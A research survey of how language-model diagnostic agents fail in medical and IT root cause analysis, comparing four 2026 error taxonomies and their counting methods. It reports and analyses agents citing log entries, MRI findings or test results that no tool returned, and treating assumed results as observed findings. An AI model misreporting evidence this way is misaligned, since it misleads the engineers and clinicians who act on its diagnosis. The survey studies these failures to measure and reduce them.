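# How language-model agents go wrong in multi-turn diagnosis: fabricated evidence, context drift and failure to backtrack

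## What an agent does when it diagnoses over many turns

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, writes some reasoning, requests an action such as a database query or a blood test, reads the result and continues. Researchers have built such agents for diagnosis, finding the disease behind a patient's symptoms or the fault behind a computer system's failure. Engineers call the computing version root cause analysis. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) describes it as identifying the fault that started a failure, which in a large system can be several components away from where anyone notices trouble.

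The agent begins with a complaint and has to collect most of the evidence itself, which takes many turns. Along the way, it may cite evidence that does not exist (fabricated evidence), lose track of what it has already checked (context drift), or hold on to an explanation that the evidence has refuted (failure to backtrack).

### Reasoning from symptoms to causes

Diagnosis rests on abduction, the inference from incomplete observations to the hypothesis that best explains them. In the logical form that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave it, someone notices a surprising fact, sees that the fact would be unremarkable if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, starts from this form and gives the example of a browser that shows an error.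 The error would be expected if the Wi-Fi were down, so the user suspects the Wi-Fi.

Salimi and colleagues split the process into generating candidate explanations and then selecting the best one. In diagnosis, an agent can select only from the causes it has generated, so if the true cause is missing, even careful ranking will produce a wrong answer that appears well reasoned. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described this danger as selecting "the best of a bad lot".

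Abduction also differs from deduction in that new information can undermine its conclusion. In a valid deduction the premises guarantee the conclusion, so no further premise can overturn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row. A friend sees them jogging together, and the best explanation is that they have made up. Then we learn that the two are former business partners with money matters still to settle. Nothing in the earlier information was false, yet the conclusion is now poorly supported. A diagnostician has to expect new findings to weaken a conclusion in this way, and more than once in a hard case.

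The game of 24, a puzzle with a checkable answer, is a useful contrast to diagnosis. The player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 by arithmetic. *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a player who has only 7 and 9 left. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them can't give 24, so anyone can see at once that this line of play has failed. The player also has all the information from the start.

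Luo and colleagues describe diagnosis as a search for the hypothesis H with the highest probability P(H | S, E, K), given the surface symptoms S, the deeper evidence E and background knowledge K. E is empty at the beginning. The agent knows about a patient's chest pain from the start, but it has a CT scan only if somebody orders one, which takes time and money. So the agent has to choose which evidence to gather before it knows the diagnosis.

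Test results seldom settle a diagnosis. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of its handbook for the engineers who keep large services running, gives an example. An engineer suspects a network failure between an application server and a database, and pings the database from a workstation. A failed ping would not confirm the suspicion, because a firewall may accept traffic only from the application server's address, in which case the same ping from that server would have succeeded. The chapter adds that other tests can only be suggestive, because some faults cannot be reproduced on demand.

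Researchers who want to measure diagnosis rather than recall of textbook facts therefore withhold evidence in their tests. Luo and colleagues hid the examination results in a collection of published medical cases that normally presents them all up front. Their agents see the complaint and a basic physical examination, and must ask for any scan or lab value. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) does the same with 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent can ask questions and order tests, but it can commit to a diagnosis only once. A second language model holds the full case file, releases what the agent asks for and refuses requests that are too vague. The instructions in *CDPR* (2026), another study of step-by-step medical diagnosis, describe good practice as keeping a short list of candidate diseases at every step and choosing the one examination that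 best separates them.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A diagnostic agent can use the same loop.

The framework, meaning the software around the model, first assembles a prompt from the instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, such as "run this command and report the output". If it is a tool call, the framework executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so the model's next piece of reasoning can use the new result. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

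In research on diagnosis, this pattern of thought, action and observation is often called ReAct. One pass through it is a turn. (Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls.) A run's trace is the written record of its reasoning, tool calls and results, in order.

Codex resends the whole history with every request, and each request stands alone, so anything the model needs to know about its earlier work must be in its context, the text it can read at that moment. A plain agent has no separate table of hypotheses and their status, or list of causes already excluded. If the agent ruled out the database as the cause in turn 3, that finding exists as a sentence in that turn's reasoning, perhaps between a long log excerpt and the next command. The model has to find that sentence again and give it due weight every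 time it decides what to do next.

Luo and colleagues blame this arrangement for fabricated evidence and context drift. At a minimum, it makes the work harder to keep track of as a run grows. The context has a maximum length, and Anthropic reports that models recall information from it less accurately as it fills up. When a history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, but Anthropic warns that aggressive shortening can drop a detail that proves important only later. Human investigators have a similar problem, and Google advises them to write down their ideas, the tests they ran and the results they saw, partly so that they do not have to repeat the steps.

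### A slow checkout

In an invented incident, a web shop's checkout has become slow. To complete an order, the checkout software reads prices and stock from a database and saves an invoice to one of six storage nodes, which are separate machines full of disks. The cause is a failing disk on a storage node, but the database and a new release of the checkout software are also plausible causes.

The agent's evidence is telemetry, the data that a system emits about its own behaviour. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* distinguishes three kinds. A log is a series of timestamped messages from a piece of software, such as "started request" or "write failed". A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate or the average response time per minute. A request trace follows a single request through every service it touches and records how long each step took. (A request trace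 describes the shop's software; the agent's own trace describes the agent's run.)

This kind of fault occurs in real systems. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collected 101 reports, from 12 institutions with large computer clusters, of hardware that kept working but ran much slower than it should. In one case, vibration cut a disk's throughput by three orders of magnitude. Firmware and drivers often retry a failed operation, which hides the error from the software above and leaves only the delay visible. The delay then spreads, as when one degraded disk caused a backlog that reached customers' virtual machines. Engineers needed days or longer to identify the fault in 41% of the cases, and in another 45% the time taken was unknown.

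A sound investigation of the checkout might run like this, one turn per number.

1. The agent requests the checkout's response times for the day. They jump at 14:05. About one order in six now takes more than five seconds, and the others still take the usual 0.4. The agent writes down the three suspects.
2. It asks for a list of recent changes. The new release reached half of the checkout servers at 13:50, fifteen minutes before the trouble began. Google's chapter recommends recent changes as a place to start, on the grounds that a working system tends to go on working until something disturbs it. For now the release is the best explanation, though timing alone proves little.
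3. It queries the database for the duration of the checkout's requests before and after 14:05. They took about five milliseconds throughout, and none had to wait in a queue. A slow database would look different, so the agent crosses it off.
4. It pulls the request traces of twenty slow orders. In all of them nearly the whole delay falls in one step, saving the invoice. A bad disk would do that. So would a release that changed the way the shop saves invoices.
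5. It looks for a measurement on which the two remaining suspects disagree. A faulty release should produce slow saves only from the updated servers, and on any storage node. A faulty disk should produce them from all servers, but on a single node. The agent sorts the slow saves both ways. They come from old and new servers alike, and every one of them went to node 4. The release is out.
6. It reads node 4's system log and disk metrics. Since 14:04 the node has been retrying writes to one particular disk, and each write there takes seconds. The node's other disks respond normally, which also excludes a bad network connection to the node, since that would slow them all.
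7. With an operator's approval, the agent directs new invoices to the other five nodes. Every order is back to 0.4 seconds. The agent reports a failing disk on node 4 and stops.

The test in turn 5 contributes most to the diagnosis. Google describes the ideal test as one with mutually exclusive alternatives, so that a single result rules one group of hypotheses in and another out. Turn 5 also overturns an earlier conclusion, because until then the release had been a reasonable leading explanation. The agent was right to continue past turn 4, because "storage is slow" would have been true but not much help to the technician who has to decide which disk to replace.

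### The same incident with each failure

Fabricated evidence is a log entry, reading or test result that the agent cites even though it appears in no tool output or input. In turn 4 of the checkout incident, the agent writes that the checkout log is full of timeout errors from the new release, but it has never opened that log.

Context drift occurs when an agent loses track of the state of the investigation and repeats finished checks or returns to hypotheses it had ruled out. In this run, the agent resends the database query from turn 3 in turn 10, as if it were still waiting for the answer. Luo and colleagues give a nearly identical example.

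Failure to backtrack means continuing to pursue an explanation despite decisive evidence against it. After turn 5, the agent still blames the release and adds that the new version must have damaged node 4 without leaving a trace in any log.

That last addition is an ad hoc auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption made only to reconcile a favoured explanation with contrary evidence. Extra assumptions are not wrong in themselves. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, two nineteenth-century astronomers kept the theory and proposed an undiscovered eighth planet. This gave observers something to look for, and they soon found Neptune. The agent, however, has no way to check for damage that no log could record.

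Published taxonomies name and divide these failures differently, and a single run can contain several of them. Luo and colleagues mention fabricated evidence that leads to a failure to backtrack. In the checkout incident, the timeout errors invented in turn 4 would be in the context alongside the real measurements from turn 5, giving the agent a reason to keep suspecting the release.

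## How the failures are classified and counted

In 2026, four research groups classified the errors they found in traces of diagnostic agents. All four studied faults in computer systems, and one also studied medical cases. Each group made its own list of failures, so the same failure appears under several names, and some lists omit a failure that other groups found in half of their cases.

### Four lists of errors

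Luo and colleagues tested how frameworks built for puzzles and mathematics perform at diagnosis. They assembled eight agents, some working alone and some in teams, which reasoned either in a single chain or through a branching search. All ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and worked on 138 medical cases and 150 incidents from the computer maker Lenovo. The researchers counted anything short of an exact match with the known diagnosis as a failure, and inspected the failures by hand.

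The paper attributes four weaknesses to existing frameworks: evidence fabrication, context drift, failed backtracking and early stopping (ending the investigation at a symptom or a broad type of fault). Its error analysis adds wrong action selection, as when an agent suspects an overloaded processor but retrieves memory figures. Across the eight agents, early stopping was the most common (64% of failures), followed by failed backtracking (53%), wrong action selection (47%), context drift (41%) and evidence fabrication (22%). The shares add up to more than 100% because one case can have several labels.

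Riddell and colleagues removed as much of the framework as they could, so that any errors would come from the model's own reasoning. Standard anomaly detectors reduced the raw telemetry to a list of alerts, which the model received at the start. An agent could then use six simple tools to look up components, their alerts and the connections between them, and it had to return three ranked hypotheses. The team tested six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, on 300 faults in two test applications, for a total of 48,000 runs. Some runs used the ReAct loop, and others used Plan-and-Execute, in which the model writes a plan before it acts. In a third set, the model received everything at once and answered without tools.

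The researchers derived a list of 16 reasoning failures from 170 outputs. It includes general faults such as fabricated evidence, gaps in diagnostic knowledge such as misreading a metric, and procedural faults such as repeating a plan without making progress. They revised the definitions over seven rounds in which a person and a language model labelled the same outputs. GPT-5 then applied the finished list to 3,073 traces, a role known as LLM judge.

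Evelien Riddell's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), gives the frequencies. In the ReAct runs, 85% of the traces contained a claim based on evidence too weak to support it, 73% contained a claimed cause that nothing supported, and 44% contained fabricated evidence. The project's web page, University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, ranks fabricated evidence among the two most common failures, but it comes third in the thesis under every workflow.

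*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in the same agent framework. It used OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 incidents that comes with its own agent. In this agent, a Controller reasons and writes instructions in plain language, and an Executor turns each instruction into Python code, runs it on the telemetry and returns a summary. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS 120B and Solar Pro 2 were each run on every incident, for a total of 1,675 runs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the component, time and reason all correct in 12.5% of incidents, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4, got all three correct in 3.9%.

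Claude Opus 4.5 first read the traces without preset categories. The researchers merged its findings into 12 "pitfalls", then had it reread the traces and answer a yes-or-no question about each pitfall, such as whether the agent had skipped a relevant component. They checked every classification themselves. Some pitfalls arise inside one half of the agent, some in the exchange between the halves, and some from the computer, such as running out of memory. The most common were "hallucination in interpretation", in 71% of runs, and incomplete exploration, in 64%.

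*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of frameworks. It uses 5,000 traces from nine frameworks on 500 incidents in a test application for booking train tickets. All nine ran on Qwen 3.5 Plus, and one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failure categories come from only the 154 runs in which ThinkDepth.ai named the wrong service, 104 with Qwen and 50 with Sonnet.

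For each type of fault, Lu and colleagues listed the queries that would have confirmed it, then judged failed traces against that list. They grouped the failures into three families, containing 12 modes in total: the agent never fetched the evidence, it misread evidence it had fetched, or its reasoning went wrong in a way that no single piece of evidence accounts for. Sonnet's most frequent failure mode was reading telemetry from the wrong side of a call between two services, and so blaming the caller for a fault in the service it called, or the reverse. Qwen's was claiming that a fault had spread from one service to another without checking any request that passed between them.

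### How the lists line up

The table lists each group's categories beside the failure they most closely match. It has a separate row for misread evidence, where the agent misinterprets a real tool result.

| | Luo and colleagues, eight agents pooled | Riddell and colleagues, ReAct runs | Kim and colleagues | Lu and colleagues, Sonnet / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages are shares of | failed cases | labelled traces | runs, unless marked as steps | failed runs |
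| Fabricated evidence | Evidence fabrication 22.2% | Fabricated evidence 44.1%; simulation or role confusion 7.1% | No category | No category |
| Misread evidence | No category | Metric interpretation error 27.5% | Hallucination in interpretation 71.2%; misattributed evidence 3.4% of steps | Semantics misread 86.0% / 61.5%; salience bias 42.0% / 32.7%; silence-as-health 30.0% / 44.2% |
| Context drift | Context drift 41.3% | Repetition or failure to resume 25.3% | Meaningless repetition 8.3% of steps | No category |
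| Failure to backtrack | Failed backtracking 52.8% | Failure to update belief 4.7%; anchoring bias 23.8% | No category | Anchor lock 28.0% / 34.6% |
| Early stopping | Early stopping 63.9% | No category | Symptom-as-cause 39.9% | Granularity gap 18.0% / 16.3% |
| Most frequent errors outside these rows | Wrong action selection 47.2% | Evidential insufficiency 85.1% | Incomplete exploration 63.9% | Schema-out claim 82.0% / 20.2%; edge untested 54.0% / 68.3% |

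Apart from Luo and colleagues, only Riddell and colleagues count invented evidence as a separate type of failure. Their judge searches the material for each alert or reading the model cites and marks it as fabricated if three quick scans find no match. Their category "simulation or role confusion" covers a similar failure, in which the model writes that it cannot call a tool, assumes a result and later treats that result as observed.

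Kim and colleagues' "hallucination in interpretation" mostly covers agents misreading real data rather than fabricating it. The judge was asked, "Did the agent misinterpret what the data means?" Some invented readings may also have been counted here, since the list has no better category for them. Lu and colleagues' "schema-out claim" also involves fabrication, but the agent invents a cause outside the permitted set, and its evidence may be genuine.

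Luo and colleagues count revived hypotheses under context drift, and no other group has a category for them. The repetition categories are also narrower than they look. Riddell and colleagues count repeated planning or deliberation that stalls the work, and Kim and colleagues count repeating an approach that has already failed. An agent that repeats a successful database query, as in the checkout incident, may not fit either description. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in general, uses separate labels, "step loop" for unjustified repetition and "context miss" for overlooking relevant information from earlier in the run. Separate labels seem better, because an agent can overlook an earlier result without repeating anything.

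Riddell and colleagues list two failures similar to failure to backtrack. "Failure to update belief" means keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts. Anchoring means fixing on an early hypothesis and neglecting the alternatives, which can happen even when no contrary evidence ever appears. Kim and colleagues have no equivalent category. Their closest pitfall is "no cross-validation" (19% of runs), in which the agent accepts a finding without testing it, so nothing has refuted the finding yet. Only Luo and colleagues' definition includes the ad hoc auxiliary hypothesis.

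As the bottom row shows, many diagnostic failures are of other kinds. An agent that never opens the relevant log will probably get the diagnosis wrong, even if it doesn't invent evidence, forget anything or cling to a wrong hypothesis. Newer models have such problems too. *CTBench* (2026), a test of troubleshooting in telecom networks, manually reviews failures by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, which missed 66 of 126 tasks, and by a second agent with Qwen3.7-Max, which missed 94. In many of these runs, the agent issued sensible commands and saw useful evidence but failed to turn it into a correct answer. It left out one of several independent causes, added superfluous ones, blamed the wrong device or broke the required answer format.

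### Early stopping

Luo and colleagues give the example of an agent that correctly reports a memory fault and then stops investigating. The cause is a leak that has used up the memory, which an operator needs to know to choose the right remedy. In the checkout incident, an agent that stopped after turn 4 would have reported that storage is slow. Early stopping differs from the other failures because the answer is incomplete but points toward the cause.

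On the Lenovo incidents, the eight agents gave an answer that was at least relevant in 78% to 87% of cases, but exactly correct in only 25% to 34%. Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to the alerts that open each case. An alert already identifies the affected component and the type of problem, so the agent reaches the right area with little effort, but getting from there to the exact answer is harder.

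The label covers both agents that run out of requests for evidence and agents that stop investigating too soon. Their reports will look similar, but a higher limit would help only the agents that run out. The researchers limited a single agent to five requests and each specialist in a team to three. They report that, on the Lenovo incidents, their own framework often used up its requests on unhelpful queries and then had to answer with whatever it had.

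Kim and colleagues count stopping too soon by choice separately from running out of steps. In 40% of their runs, the agent mistook a symptom for the root cause, typically the first anomaly it found, while only 4% of runs used up all their steps. This suggests that stopping too soon by choice is much more common, at least for the OpenRCA agent. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) similarly reports that this agent often leaves some of the available files unexamined and tends to pick the first anomaly it detects.

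Lu and colleagues' figure for the "granularity gap", a failure to trace the fault to the specific failing unit, is lower at 16% to 18%. This is partly because they count a run as correct if it names the right service, so an agent that stops there without learning what is wrong with the service is not counted as a failure.

Riddell and colleagues have no category for early stopping, perhaps because their agents must choose a location and a fault type from fixed lists, which leaves little room for a vague answer. They do count the opposite error, in which the agent blames one copy of a service when the evidence points only to the service as a whole, and they found it in 29% of ReAct traces. Pressing an agent for a more specific answer could therefore replace one error with the other.

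### Why the percentages are not comparable

The figures in a row of the table can't be compared across studies. If the figure for failure to backtrack is ten times as high in one study as in another, for example, that doesn't mean the failure is ten times as common. The studies differ in their models and incidents, and several features of the counting also prevent the comparison.

Two of the groups report failure types as shares of failed cases, so comparing how often models fail in a given way also requires their total numbers of failures. Sonnet failed on 50 of the 500 incidents and Qwen on 104. Anchor lock, in which the agent keeps an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence, appears in 28% of Sonnet's failures and 35% of Qwen's. That is 14 runs for Sonnet and 36 for Qwen, so Qwen failed in this way more than twice as often. Misread semantics appears in a larger share of Sonnet's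 failures than Qwen's (86% against 62%) but in fewer runs (43 against 64).

Successful runs also contain errors, which a study that codes only failed runs will miss. Lu and colleagues later applied their list to every run on another benchmark, covering six frameworks and two models. Incorrect runs had 3.3 different failure modes on average and correct runs had 0.7. Misread semantics occurred in 12% of all unmodified runs. Counting every run is probably a substantial reason this figure is lower than 62% or 86%, but the incidents and most of the frameworks also differed.

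The percentages from Luo and colleagues also have an unclear denominator. The text defines them as shares of failed cases, yet nearly all of them correspond to a whole number of cases out of 288, the total number of test cases including successes. A denominator of 288 does not fit either, because it would give the researchers' own framework 161 failed cases with wrong action selection, when the automatic grading implies only 138 failed cases. It seems safest to treat the percentages as a rough ranking. They also combine medical and computing cases for the eight agents, so they give no separate rate for fabricated evidence in medicine.

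In one table, Kim and colleagues report pitfalls within one half of the agent as percentages of runs and those in the exchange between the halves as percentages of steps, although the table's heading gives the total as 1,675 runs. Dividing the counts by the step percentages gives a total of about 2,155 steps, far fewer than the roughly 18,600 steps in 1,675 runs at 11.1 steps each.

How common context drift appears depends a good deal on whether it is counted by step or by run. If 8.3% of steps are pointless repetitions and a run has about 11 steps, there is nearly one repetition per run on average. Almost every run could have one, or a few runs could consist mostly of repetitions. The repetitions seem somewhat clustered, since GPT-5 mini accounts for 116 of the 179, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Solar Pro 2 for none.

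Riddell and colleagues count a trace as containing fabricated evidence if any of its three hypotheses does. The agent had to supply three even when it had grounds for only one, and the researchers noticed that models often "reach" for the second and third. The fabrication rate for leading hypotheses alone would presumably be lower than 44%. Once the judge found a fabrication in a hypothesis, its instructions were to stop checking that hypothesis for misread metrics, wrong timing and other errors of that kind, so the 27.5% rate for misread metrics is probably too low.

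The setup also limits which errors a model can make. Failure to update belief appeared in 0.1% of traces when the model received all the evidence at once, compared with 4.7% under ReAct and 12.7% under Plan-and-Execute. The low single-pass rate is weak evidence of how readily the model changes its mind, because a model that answers in one pass receives no later evidence to ignore. The model can fabricate evidence in any setup, and fabrication was most frequent in the single-pass runs, at 52%.

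These differences combine in the reported rates of failure to backtrack, which are 4.7% for Riddell and colleagues' "failure to update belief", 28% to 35% for Lu and colleagues' "anchor lock", and 53% for Luo and colleagues' "failed backtracking". The lowest rate is a share of all labelled traces, while the others are shares of failures. It also comes from a setting in which the alerts were available from the start, so tool results had fewer chances to contradict an earlier claim. Its definition is also strict, because the judge must find both the original claim and the later evidence that contradicts it.

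The same caution applies to the word "hallucination". Kim and colleagues' 71% measures how often agents misread real data. It can look like a measure of how often they make things up, but no such figure can be extracted from it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), another benchmark for cloud incidents, avoids this problem by describing overlapping behaviours in its traces, such as misinterpreting useful evidence or failing to change course when a line of inquiry weakens, and expressly not estimating how common they are.

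### How far to trust the labels

All of these counts depend on someone, or some model, reading a long trace and deciding what went wrong. The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of items on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

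Kappa can be much lower than plain agreement when reviewers reject very few items, as one of Lu and colleagues' checks shows. Besides labelling failures, the team mapped how each fault had spread from service to service, and two reviewers accepted or rejected each map. One accepted 96.8% of the maps and the other 96.6%, so by chance alone they would agree on 93.6% (0.968 × 0.966 + 0.032 × 0.034). They actually agreed on 97.4%, which gives a moderate kappa of about 0.59, calculated as (0.974 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936). For 180 failure labels from the later benchmark, the reviewers agreed on 97.2% and kappa was 0.53.

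In both checks, the reviewers judged existing labels, which is a reasonable way to catch wrong labels but less likely to reveal missing ones. In a more demanding check of the 154 failed runs, two authors coded each trace independently and chose exactly the same set of codes in 144 cases (93.5%). That is high agreement for a list of 12 overlapping modes, but the same two people had developed the list together. Readers who had only the written definitions might agree less often.

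Riddell and colleagues report a high kappa of 0.92, but it comes from 30 traces, about 1% of those that GPT-5 labelled. Two of the authors reviewed these traces. The paper doesn't make clear whether the kappa measures agreement between the two authors or between the authors and the judge, and it mentions a 95% confidence interval without giving the values. The University of Waterloo page presents the kappa as agreement between the judge and human labels.

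Thirty traces are also too few to test the rarer categories. Failure to update belief occurs in roughly 5% of the labelled traces, so a sample of this size should contain only one or two examples. The high kappa is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 can recognise that failure. The judge also had the correct diagnosis. It was instructed not to mark an error merely because the agent's answer was wrong, but access to the diagnosis may still have affected which errors it marked.

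Kim and colleagues checked all of Claude Opus 4.5's classifications by hand, which is far more human review than 30 traces, but they report no agreement figure. Luo and colleagues report none for their manual inspection either. Kim and colleagues' classifications could be biased because one Claude model was labelling the runs of another. Riddell and colleagues chose a judge from outside their set of tested models because LLM judges may favour their own output. Kim and colleagues' results show no sign that Opus was lenient towards Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest rate of misreading of the five models (79.5%). *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* compared the labels in its error analysis with those of two site reliability engineers and found that they agreed.

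Results from Bi and colleagues give independent reason to be careful with LLM judges. They inserted a failure into each of a set of successful runs, so that the errors were known. When models were simply asked to identify the failure, the best one, GPT-5.1, was right only 18% of the time. Bi and colleagues' own method, which converts the trace into a structured outline and then checks for one type of failure at a time, reached between 28% and 54% on the same traces. The 18% figure should not be applied to Riddell and colleagues' labels, because their judge also worked through a checklist with definitions and examples, and it could mark every error it found without having to pick the decisive one. But the results suggest that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on how the task is set up, and that 30 traces are weak grounds for trusting it.

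Even a perfect labeller would see only the trace. A model generates its written reasoning as text, just as it does its final answer, and that reasoning need not reflect the internal computation that led to the next tool call. In Riddell and colleagues' study, the model had to justify every tool call, so it wrote part of the recorded reasoning to meet that requirement. When Kim and colleagues added warnings about common pitfalls to the prompt, the agent acknowledged the warnings in its trace and then made the same mistakes.

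Some failures are easier to label than others. A labeller can check whether an agent cited a log entry that no tool returned by comparing the citation with the tool results, and can find repeated queries in the list of tool calls. Lu and colleagues also used this kind of record to classify the purpose of more than 92,000 database queries, basing each label on the query and its result, not the agent's explanation.

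Failure to backtrack is harder to establish because it concerns what the agent still believes. Riddell and colleagues' judge marks anchoring when fewer than two reasonable alternatives appear in the text, so a model that considers several causes but writes down only one would get the same label as a model that considers only one.

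## Fabricated and misread evidence

Papers on diagnostic agents use the word "hallucination" for at least five different errors. An agent may cite a record that does not exist, assume the result of a tool call and later treat it as real, misread a genuine result, read more into another agent's summary than it supports, or name a cause outside the permitted list. A check that catches one of these errors can fail to catch another.

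### Five errors under one name

The agent in the checkout incident invented a record when it cited timeout errors from a log it had never opened. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that did open the application log and found it normal, but still reported a "Connection Refused" entry to support its theory of a failed database connection. In one of their medical cases, an agent suspected vertebral osteomyelitis, an infection of the spinal bones, and then received a negative MRI report. It described bone marrow swelling that the report did not contain, and confidently but wrongly diagnosed the infection.

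An assumed tool result does harm when the agent states the assumption openly but later treats it as a finding. Suppose that in turn 6 the agent asks for node 4's disk metrics and the monitoring system rejects the request. The agent writes that it will assume normal write times for now. Three turns later it lists "disk metrics normal" among its findings and rules out the disk. Riddell and colleagues told their LLM judge to look for this pattern and grade its severity, from lowest if the model never uses the assumption in its final claims to highest if all three of its hypotheses depend on it. That scale seems right, since an engineer may also reason provisionally about a reading that is not available yet.

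An agent misreads evidence when it takes a real record to mean something it doesn't. In Riddell and colleagues' data, an alert marks a metric as "up" if it rises more than three standard deviations above its mean, and "down" if it falls more than three below. Their instructions to the judge give the example of a model that cites a "down" memory alert as a sign of high memory use. In another example, a web service logs an error in a service that it depends on, and the model blames the web service. An agent would make the equivalent mistake in the checkout incident if it concluded from turn 4 that the checkout software is at fault because its request traces contain the delay. Most of what Kim and colleagues count as "hallucination in interpretation" is of this kind.

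Agents can also misread genuine logs from a healthy system. In *Between Promise and Pain*, Cornacchia, Alabdulaal and colleagues (2025) asked agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 to check test applications for problems, including in some runs with no fault. In one of these fault-free setups, a database started later than a service that needed it. The service logged failed connections and kept retrying until the database was ready, and the last line of its log showed a normal start. An engineer would have recognised this easily, but the agents ran long series of connectivity tests, and some tried to repair unrelated components.

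Lu and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the checkout incident. A disk fault on a storage node showed up only as slow responses in the services that used it. The agent blamed an advertising service that had been noisy all along and never examined the storage. Comparing the service's behavior with the period before the fault would have shown that the noise predated it. In their main study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no such comparison in 26% of its failed runs, and Qwen 3.5 Plus made none in 52%.

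In a system with two or more agents, one agent can conclude more from another's summary than the summary supports. In Kim and colleagues' framework, the Controller sees the Executor's summary but not its code. Suppose the Controller in the checkout incident asks whether slow saves come only from servers with the new release. The Executor writes code that searches only those servers, and reports that all the slow saves it found came from updated servers. The report is accurate, but the Controller concludes from it that the old servers are fast, and continues to blame the release. Kim and colleagues call this "misattributed evidence".

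The fifth error concerns the answer more than the evidence. Lu and colleagues required their agents to describe the fault using a prescribed set of states, and they call a description outside that set a schema-out claim. If the states for the checkout incident were "disk fault", "network fault" and "software defect", an agent that reported "invoice lock starvation" would have made this error, even if every measurement it cited was genuine.

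Such claims appeared in 82% of Sonnet's failed runs and 20% of Qwen's, but in only about twice as many runs for Sonnet (41, against 21 for Qwen). Lu and colleagues dropped the category for a second benchmark because the frameworks there constrained the answers in ways that made the rates incomparable. A framework that accepts only listed values could bring the rate to zero without improving the reasoning.

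### Missing data read as health

A component may send no error messages because it is working, or because it has stopped sending anything. Suppose node 4 keeps its own log on the failing disk and can't write to it after 14:04. The agent searches for errors on node 4 after 14:05, finds none and rules the node out, even though the other five nodes have kept recording routine messages. Lu and colleagues call this kind of error "silence-as-health", a label they also apply to flat readings. They found it in 15 of Sonnet's 50 failed runs and 46 of Qwen's 104.

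An empty result can also mean that the agent requested the wrong data. Kim and colleagues found that the agent had analysed the wrong time window in 23% of runs, mostly because it confused time zones. An agent that is off by several hours may examine a period before the fault began and find a healthy system. In 28 of Cornacchia and colleagues' runs, the agent requested the logs of a service called "service-name", a placeholder, even though it could have listed the real services first. If a tool answers such a request with an empty result instead of an error message, the agent can easily conclude that nothing is wrong.

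Partly missing data is harder to notice. *DUDA-Bench* (Song, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on urban diagnosis, where they have to find problems such as sprawl or heat islands in satellite images, maps and population data. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes computed statistics over grids that were mostly missing values. The code ran without an error, so nothing prompted the agent to check. In one successful run, by contrast, visible errors led the same model to check which pixels contained valid data and which years were available before it compared anything.

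A human investigator can guard against this by running a query that must return something if the data source is working. In the checkout incident, the agent could check whether node 4 had sent any messages at all since 14:04. Lu and colleagues' list of query purposes includes such checks, for restarts, silence and whether a component is still exporting data. Qwen's failed runs lacked any specific check of a component's resources or running state more often than Sonnet's did (63% against 34%), and Qwen also more often interpreted silence as a sign that a component was healthy. This suggests that the missing check may lead to the misreading, but two models are not enough to establish it.

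### Proposed causes

Kim and colleagues suggest that the agent imposes a coherent narrative on the data, which they link to a "generative bias" in language models. This is plausible because a model generates text that fits what comes before it. After the agent has argued for several turns that the new release is at fault, a sentence about timeout errors in the release's log fits better than one about an uneventful log, whatever the log contains.

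This remains a proposal. Kim and colleagues found that prompts which led the agent to data it had neglected left its rate of misreading about the same. That suggests the agent needed more than better instructions, but it doesn't identify what was wrong. The osteomyelitis case, in which the agent invented a finding right after the evidence turned against its hypothesis, is weaker support than it looks. Luo and colleagues define evidence fabrication as inventing evidence to support a biased hypothesis, so the fabrications they count will favour the agent's hypothesis whatever the cause. A fairer test would collect every invented finding, including those that count against the favoured hypothesis, and check whether a clear majority support it.

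Another explanation is that the agent fills a gap left by a tool call that failed, returned nothing or was never made. The best evidence is for calls that were never made. In Riddell and colleagues' study, each hypothesis had to include the route by which the fault had spread through the system. The model received a full map of the system in the single-pass runs, but had to look up the connections in the ReAct runs. Qwen 3 4B, one of the two smallest models, used its tools to explore the map in only 23.4% of ReAct runs, compared with an average of about 94.5% for the other models.

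The routes were worse as a result. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one of the three proposed routes existed on the map.

| | First application, single pass | First application, ReAct | Second application, single pass | Second application, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 24% | 2% | 37% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 73% | 45% | 73% |

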